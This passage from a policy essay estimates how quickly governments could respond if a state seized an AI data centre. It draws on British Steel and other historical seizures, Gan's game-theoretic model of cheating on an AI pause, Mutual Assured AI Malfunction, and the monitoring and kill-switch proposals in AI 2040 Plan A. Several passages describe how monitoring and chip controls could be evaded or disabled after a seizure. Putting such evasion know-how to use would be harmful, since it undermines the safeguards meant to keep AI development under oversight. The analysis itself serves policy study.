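British Steel is a more encouraging example. In April 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close Britain's last two blast furnaces. Ministers recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and by that evening they had the power to direct the company. Jingye remained the legal owner for another 15 months, until 16 July 2026, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. The furnaces kept running throughout, because the plant was in Britain, as were its workers, who wanted it to stay open. Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* (2026) reports that this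 cost the government around £1.3 million a day. In a counter-seizure, working control matters much more than ownership, and the government could argue about compensation later.

American law might be slower to allow a takeover. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will tighten its control of AI companies in stages, partly because a direct takeover would raise constitutional and other legal questions that would be hard to settle quickly. It also describes a 2026 dispute over access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model that the government temporarily restricted. Officials, intelligence agencies and companies seem to have improvised the decision, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it.

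A president might seize a facility first and defend the seizure in court afterwards. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and told their managers to keep running them for the government. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. In an AI crisis, control for that long might be enough to affect the outcome.

### Takeovers of data centres, and exercises

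There is no public record of a government taking over a working AI data centre in 2025 or 2026. The nearest cases are police raids and orders to sell.

On 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators searched two data centres and three businesses, arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers in an investigation of a hosting network under European Union sanctions. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that news of the sanctions had leaked nearly two weeks before the EU announced them in 2025, and that the network's assets moved to a new company in the meantime. The raid came about a year after the announcement. A government planning to take over an AI cluster would have to keep its plan much more secret, because the operator could copy or delete the weights in minutes.

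Orders to sell are even slower. Two years after the Chinese-controlled company MineOne bought a data centre site in Wyoming, the White House ordered it to remove its equipment, and a local official expected the process to take another 90 to 120 days, according to CoStar News.

Crisis exercises could help fill this gap, but there appear to be no published timings from exercises for a decision to counter-seize an AI cluster. A useful exercise would measure the time from the first report of soldiers at the gate until the government's engineers had a job running on a real cluster. Players who only discuss the decision might reach it in an afternoon, because they don't risk a war or a lawsuit.

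### An estimate of response time

The estimates in the table are rough judgments for an open seizure. The quick times assume that a government has prepared thoroughly.

| Step | Prepared | Unprepared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the seizure | Minutes to hours | Hours to a day |
| Decide on a response | Hours to days | Weeks to months |
| Counter-seizure: legal control | Hours | Days to weeks |
| Counter-seizure: working control | Hours to days | Weeks to more than a year |
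| Counter-action: air or missile strike | About a day | Weeks to months |
| Counter-action: retaking the site | A week or more | Months, if possible |

A prepared government might therefore complete a counter-seizure in one day to about two weeks. An unprepared one would more likely need one to six months, or longer if the operator resisted from abroad.

Rivals that respond within two weeks could still compete with a seizing state that has to train its own model. If the training takes four months, rivals who start an equal effort two weeks later will be 88 per cent of the way through when the seizing state finishes. But a two-week response would be much too slow to stop the seizing state from using a captured model that it can run within hours.

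These figures come from a few cases chosen because they resemble a seized AI cluster in some way, not from a sample of all seizures. Choosing different cases could change the figures a lot. Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in the spring of 1951, and Britain and the United States helped overthrow its government in August 1953, more than two years later. Many other nationalisations led to no military response. No government in these cases believed that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. That belief might make leaders act within hours, or make them more afraid of starting a war.

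Preparation could save the most time at the decision step. Governments could agree on the penalties in advance, as Baruch proposed, and pass laws that let ministers take control of a cluster as soon as another state seizes one. They could also station their own engineers at the site, hold working keys in the country and rehearse the handover. For counter-action, they could keep attack plans up to date and forces close enough to avoid a six-day voyage. Governments would find it harder to prepare for not knowing what the seizing state is running, unless the clusters already had monitoring equipment that kept sending data after a seizure.

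No plan can bind a government to risk nuclear war once a seizure happens. A false alarm could also trigger automatic penalties. A government that has the engineers and keys in place to take over its own cluster within hours has also done most of the preparation needed to carry out the first seizure itself.

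## Whether the response window is long enough: models of AI agreements

A prepared government can probably respond in time if a rival seizes a cluster that holds only chips. If the cluster holds a usable model, nobody is likely to respond quickly enough to stop the rival from running it, so the outcome depends on how much the rival can do with a lead of days or weeks. In the most detailed model of AI agreements, the responding country has about one to twelve months to act. These figures illustrate how the response window works and are not forecasts.

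### A model of cheating on a pause

Gan imagines that two countries agree to stop making their AI models more capable while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. It then secretly resumes work, and the leader stays paused until it notices and reacts. The leader keeps its lead if

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

where the catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen model. (If the pause would end before the leader reacted, the time left in the pause replaces the two delays.)

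The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*. The catch-up time in months is then

time = ln(1 + *δ* × *G* / *a*) / *δ*

For example, suppose that diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. The follower catches up in ln(4.9) / 0.132 = 12 months. That is twice its six-month lag, because diffusion contributes less as the gap closes and the follower must close most of the last part through its own research.

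The full model also lets research speed up as computing power grows and AI models improve. Gan chose its settings so that catching up takes 12 months at the start. This figure is an assumption based on a judgment by the AI Futures Project.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Gan's model also gives six months if the follower has kept pace entirely through its own research. The time needed to catch up therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on American ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks they rely on them a lot, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

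### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Both countries keep installing chips while they wait. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, a country has 16 times the computing power and can restart its research at four times the original pace. Diffusion does not speed up as much, so the catch-up time falls only by about half, from 12 months to 5.74.

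A response that was fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow. If the leader reacts ten months after the follower starts cheating, it is still ahead if the cheating started on the first day. If the cheating started after a year, the follower catches up in 8.61 months, before the leader reacts.

Gan then asks how long the window must be for both countries to want the agreement. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a successful secret advance at 3.2.

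1. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it isn't. For honesty to pay as well, the chance of being caught must be at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.
2. If detection is equally likely at any moment, this requires ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383 expected detections within the window.
3. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating. Monitoring costs 27 for each expected detection a month, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 detections a month.
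4. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time drops below this window 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. If the leader needs one month to put its response into effect, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8.

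Monitoring at this level makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. The monitoring therefore offers little protection if one success could give that country a decisive advantage.

The window is shorter if the two countries are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. If the countries have equally capable models, a country that cheats pulls ahead immediately, so Gan instead considers how long it needs to build a decisive lead. The table gives the window for four cases, depending on when the cheating starts.

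| Situation | Start of pause | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months behind, much less computing power | 12 months | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| Six months behind, equal computing power | 4.4 months | 2.37 | 1.22 |
| Equal models, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | 7.02 | 3.86 |
| Equal models, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6 months | 3.26 | 1.71 |

In the last two rows, the lead is measured in months of full-speed research at the start of the pause.

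These results depend on guesses. Gan writes that there is no evidence for choosing the values the countries place on survival and control, and those values help determine the critical window. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9, even with an instant response. The general pattern, that each country has less and less time to react to the other as long as countries keep adding chips, is more believable than any of the dates.

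### How an open seizure changes the window

An open seizure removes most of the detection delay, so the 6.89-month critical window, which comes from the cost of finding secret cheating, matters much less. The responding country mainly needs its implementation delay to be shorter than the time the seizing state still needs to gain a decisive advantage.

If the seizing state is six months behind and captures only chips, a prepared government has time to respond in every version of the model. Judging by past seizures, it could act within about two weeks, and the shortest catch-up time in the table is 1.22 months, or about five weeks. An unprepared government that took one to six months could easily be too late in that case.

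If the cluster holds the leader's own weights, the seizing state has the best model on the first day and needs no time to catch up. Gan's case of two countries with equally capable models is the closest match to this.

If a 12-month lead is decisive and the seizure happens two years into a pause, the seizing state would need 3.86 months to gain that lead under Gan's formula. Research capacity doubles each year, so it would have grown from 1 to 2 during the first year of full-speed work. Two years into the pause, it is already at 4. The state makes the same progress as in that first year when its capacity grows by 1 again, from 4 to 5, which takes less time because it is an increase of only a quarter.

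This estimate is too fast for a state with one captured cluster, because it assumes that the state has as much computing power as the leader. With a quarter as much computing power, its research capacity would be half as large. It would have to grow from 2 to 3, which would take about 7 months, or nearly 9 if the state could not add any chips.

Nobody knows whether a decisive lead is 12 months of progress, six months, or some other amount. If the captured model were already capable enough to defeat a rival, there would be no time to respond, but the evidence on nuclear forces makes it unlikely that 2026 models are that capable.

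### What a head start is worth

Even a quick response leaves the seizing state with a head start. Suppose that it and its rivals have equal clusters, begin with the same model, and double their model's capability every *T* months. If the rivals begin *d* months later, then *t* months after the seizure the two sides have improved their models by factors of 2^(*t*/*T*) and 2^((*t*−*d*)/*T*). Dividing the first by the second gives

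ratio = 2^(*d*/*T*)

which does not depend on *t*. The seizing state's model stays ahead by the same ratio for as long as both sides keep going.

| Head start | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 1.002 | 1.006 | 1.02 |
| Two weeks | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| Three months | 1.19 | 1.68 | 8 |
| Six months | 1.41 | 2.83 | 64 |

If capability doubles every four months, after two weeks the seizing state has a model 9 per cent more capable than its rivals'. If capability doubles every month, a three-month delay leaves the rivals with a model one-eighth as capable as the seizing state's.

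The rivals are worse off here than in the comparison of two plants that make bomb material at a steady rate. With the plants, the trailing side's stock rises every month as a fraction of the leader's, so a delay matters less as time passes. With AI, that fraction never rises, because both sides' models improve in proportion to how capable they already are.

The rivals can still catch up if their clusters are larger. If they double their model's capability every three months and the seizing state takes four, they catch up after four times the length of the seizing state's head start. They would close a two-week head start two months after the seizure, and a three-month head start after a year.

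If progress speeds up on both sides, the head start becomes more valuable. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the one before. A two-week head start then gives a ratio of 1.08 when the rivals begin, 1.14 after six months and 1.86 after a year. The calculation stops making sense soon after that, because it implies infinitely many doublings within about 13 months. There is dispute over how likely such an acceleration is on one captured cluster, and the rough measurements so far point to slower progress.

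A ratio of capabilities does not show whether the advantage is decisive. Capability has no natural unit, so "eight times as capable" might mean that a model can complete tasks that are eight times longer or that it makes an eighth as many mistakes, and neither necessarily lets a state find every enemy submarine. A ratio of 1.09 could matter more than a ratio of 8 if the small lead was just enough for the stronger model to break into a command system that the weaker model couldn't break into.

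Measuring the head start in time is more useful. Under these assumptions, the rivals reach every level of capability *d* months after the seizing state does. An advantage is decisive only if the state can win within those *d* months, or can use them to stop its rivals from following. Two weeks might be enough to attack many computer networks, but not to build an ocean-wide sensor system or thousands of interceptors.

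The state's best use of those two weeks may be to attack the clusters its rivals are preparing to use. Keeping them offline for three months would turn a modest head start into a large one. Rivals planning a counter-seizure should therefore prepare to protect their own clusters as well as to start them quickly.

### Comparing the responses

A counter-seizure lets the rivals compete but does not slow the seizing state. The other responses try to stop or slow the work on the seized cluster.

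| Response | Effect on the seizing state | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counter-seizure | None directly | Head start remains |
| Cutting network links | Hinders attacks abroad | The model runs without them |
| Cutting power | Stops most work on the site | The host controls the grid |
| Sabotage by software | Stops or corrupts work | Usually needs access beforehand |
| Bombing | Destroys chips | May start a war; weights may be elsewhere |

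Cutting the cluster's links to the outside world would achieve little. A model already on the machines can do research without an internet connection, and the seizing state has other ways to get online to attack foreign networks. A cut could even help that state by blocking data from monitoring equipment or an order from abroad to shut the cluster down. This would not be a problem if the chips needed regular permits to keep running, because they would stop when new permits failed to arrive.

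Power is a better target because a large cluster uses hundreds of megawatts, which a government would struggle to replace quickly. But foreign governments usually can't cut that power without hacking or bombing the host country's grid, which could also leave hospitals and homes without electricity.

Bombing could stop a state that still has to train its model, but it would only slow one that had copied working weights to other sites. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, a state that lost 90 per cent of its chips would keep about 32 per cent of its research speed, and its doubling time would rise from four months to about 12.6 months.

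Combining an attack with a counter-seizure would be much more effective than either response alone:

1. The seizing state works alone for three months and completes 3 / 4 = 0.75 of a doubling.
2. Its rivals then take over an equal cluster at home and destroy 90 per cent of the seizing state's chips.
3. Each month, the rivals now complete 1 / 4 = 0.25 of a doubling, and the seizing state 1 / 12.6 = 0.079.
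4. The gap closes in 0.75 / (0.25 − 0.079) = 4.4 months.

The rivals catch up only because of the attack. This assumes that they can find 90 per cent of the chips in use and that the state does not retaliate against their cluster. Finding the chips would be hard if the state had already spread the work over several sites.

### Deterring a seizure by threatening sabotage

Governments could also try to deter a seizure by threatening to sabotage whatever the state had gained. In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a general form of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would disable the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers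 are already in this position, whether or not they have said so.

A common objection is that rivals may not notice the bid in time. The important advance might be an algorithm on a few researchers' computers, and spies could miss it or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Supporters can reply that a project to build superintelligence would probably need enormous data centres and thousands of staff, which would be hard to hide. The objection is weaker still if a cluster is seized openly, though rivals might not know whether the captured weights worked or where the copies were.

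It is also unclear what should count as an aggressive bid, since developers improve their models a little at a time. A state might cross its rivals' line by accident, or so gradually that they have no clear moment to act. Nuclear deterrence has held despite much similar vagueness. Governments could also remove most of the vagueness about AI by naming the seizure of a data centre in a treaty, as Baruch wanted to do for atomic plants.

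A more serious problem is that sabotage may only delay the project. The state can repair its machines, move underground or spread the work over many sites. If the state expects repeated sabotage, it may decide the project is not worth starting, which is the purpose of the threat. The threat works better against a state that expects to train for four months than against one that could copy finished weights in minutes.

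Rivals might also be too afraid of war to carry out the threat, especially against a nuclear-armed state. Supporters of the threat would have rivals start with cyberattacks that kill nobody and escalate only if those failed, but each step takes time.

Gan shows how a threat can fail even if no one goes to war. In the model, the leader threatens to restart its own research, but will do so only if it would rather race than keep waiting while its rival advances. In the main example, restarting wins back control worth 1.2 and brings losses of 0.8, so the threat is believable. But in Gan's wider scenario, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race from the beginning. At that level of risk, the leader would prefer to let the follower win, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race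 safe enough. A bombing threat would have to meet a similar test, with the danger of war added to the losses.

Gan cites a 2025 paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who point out that advances in technology can make even a believable threat only a temporary deterrent. A captured model that was good at defending networks could gradually protect the seizing state from cyberattacks, so rivals would have to launch any such attacks early.

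### What a ban on large training runs would do

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues intend the inspections to catch secret violations and accept that they would not prevent open ones. Members would respond to open violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the work directly.

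A state that seized a large cluster could break the limit of 10²⁴ operations before diplomats had met. The example cluster of 200,000 chips does 8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so the state's breakout time would be 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours. Repeating Grok 4's training run would still take 72 days.

Better methods would shorten both times. If training became three times as efficient each year, the state would need a ninth as many operations after two years and could match Grok 4 in about eight days. This is one reason the draft also bans research into better AI algorithms. Governments will find it much harder to stop people from devising better algorithms than to count the chips in a building, which is fairly easy.

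Scher and colleagues raise the objection that their draft agreement leaves too little time to stop a state that openly breaks it. They estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that supply them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. The draft instead keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI models. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

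The planners of 1946 made a similar choice when they kept dangerous plants to get atomic power and tried to lengthen the warning time in other ways. The draft gives up a decade of warning to keep existing AI in use, but it offers less to make up for that loss, because its verification measures mainly help to detect secret work.

Finke recommends that a state lawfully leaving an agreement give four months' notice. That period is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, and would give the other members time to stay ahead. It would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. A state that seizes a cluster gives no notice and does not have to build a data centre, so the other members lose all four months.

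Finke also describes a more hopeful arrangement in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. If the keys worked, the response could take effect almost at once. But in the main analysis, Finke assumes that members lack this power and comply mostly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is unlikely to restrain a government that is ready to send soldiers into a data centre.

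### Plan A and the destruction of new chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes what the AI Futures Project thinks governments should do. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, let AI improve under a shared limit, pause in 2035 when models match the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

Plan A would put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both countries can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, its designers expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

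After a seizure, that decade could shrink to about 15 months. A government that openly took over the audited data centres on its territory could have the 98.5 per cent, about 66 times as many chips as the secret project, and by the square-root rule it could do research about eight times as fast. This estimate is very crude, since the rule comes from Gan's model and the decade from another, and its closeness to the planners' "year or more" is a coincidence.

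Kokotajlo is especially worried about what happens if the agreement collapses. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the countries might then race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had without the pause. At Gan's rate of growth, a tenfold increase takes 20 months.

Plan A proposes destroying the chips added since the agreement began. Each country would hold kill switches for its rival's new data centres, or both would build their new data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's sites without bombing a nuclear power's homeland. In Gan's model, destroying the added chips could in principle undo the effect of a two-year pause, raising the follower's catch-up time from 5.74 months back to 12.

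Kill switches are the fastest response in any of these plans, if they work. *5 plan a scenarios*, a LessWrong post, points out that it may be hard to stop someone with physical access from disabling a chip's controls, and that blowing up a data centre is much easier than detecting such tampering from the other side of the world. A host state has this access, so the switch might have to act within hours of a seizure, before the state's engineers could remove it.

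Building data centres in third countries creates a different risk. China borders Mongolia, so it could quickly destroy an American data centre there, but it could also capture it. If China held the only kill switch, it would have no reason to use it after capturing the site, so the owner would need its own switch.

The auditing equipment is also unfinished, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years to get ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that even perfect monitoring would show only whether a country had broken the agreement, and would not give the country a reason to stay once the agreement no longer suited it. This is a good objection to relying on inspections alone. The kill switches are meant to provide that reason by ensuring that a country that leaves cannot keep its new chips.

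The pause in Plan A lasts five years, while in Gan's main example cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses would keep cooperation worthwhile for longer, as would a shared commitment to safety research, which extends the period to 25.5 months in that example.

Plan A would also deliberately let several countries reach similar levels of AI. In Gan's model, this makes secret cheating more dangerous, because a rival close behind needs less time to catch up. But it makes an open seizure less rewarding, because other governments would already have comparable models.
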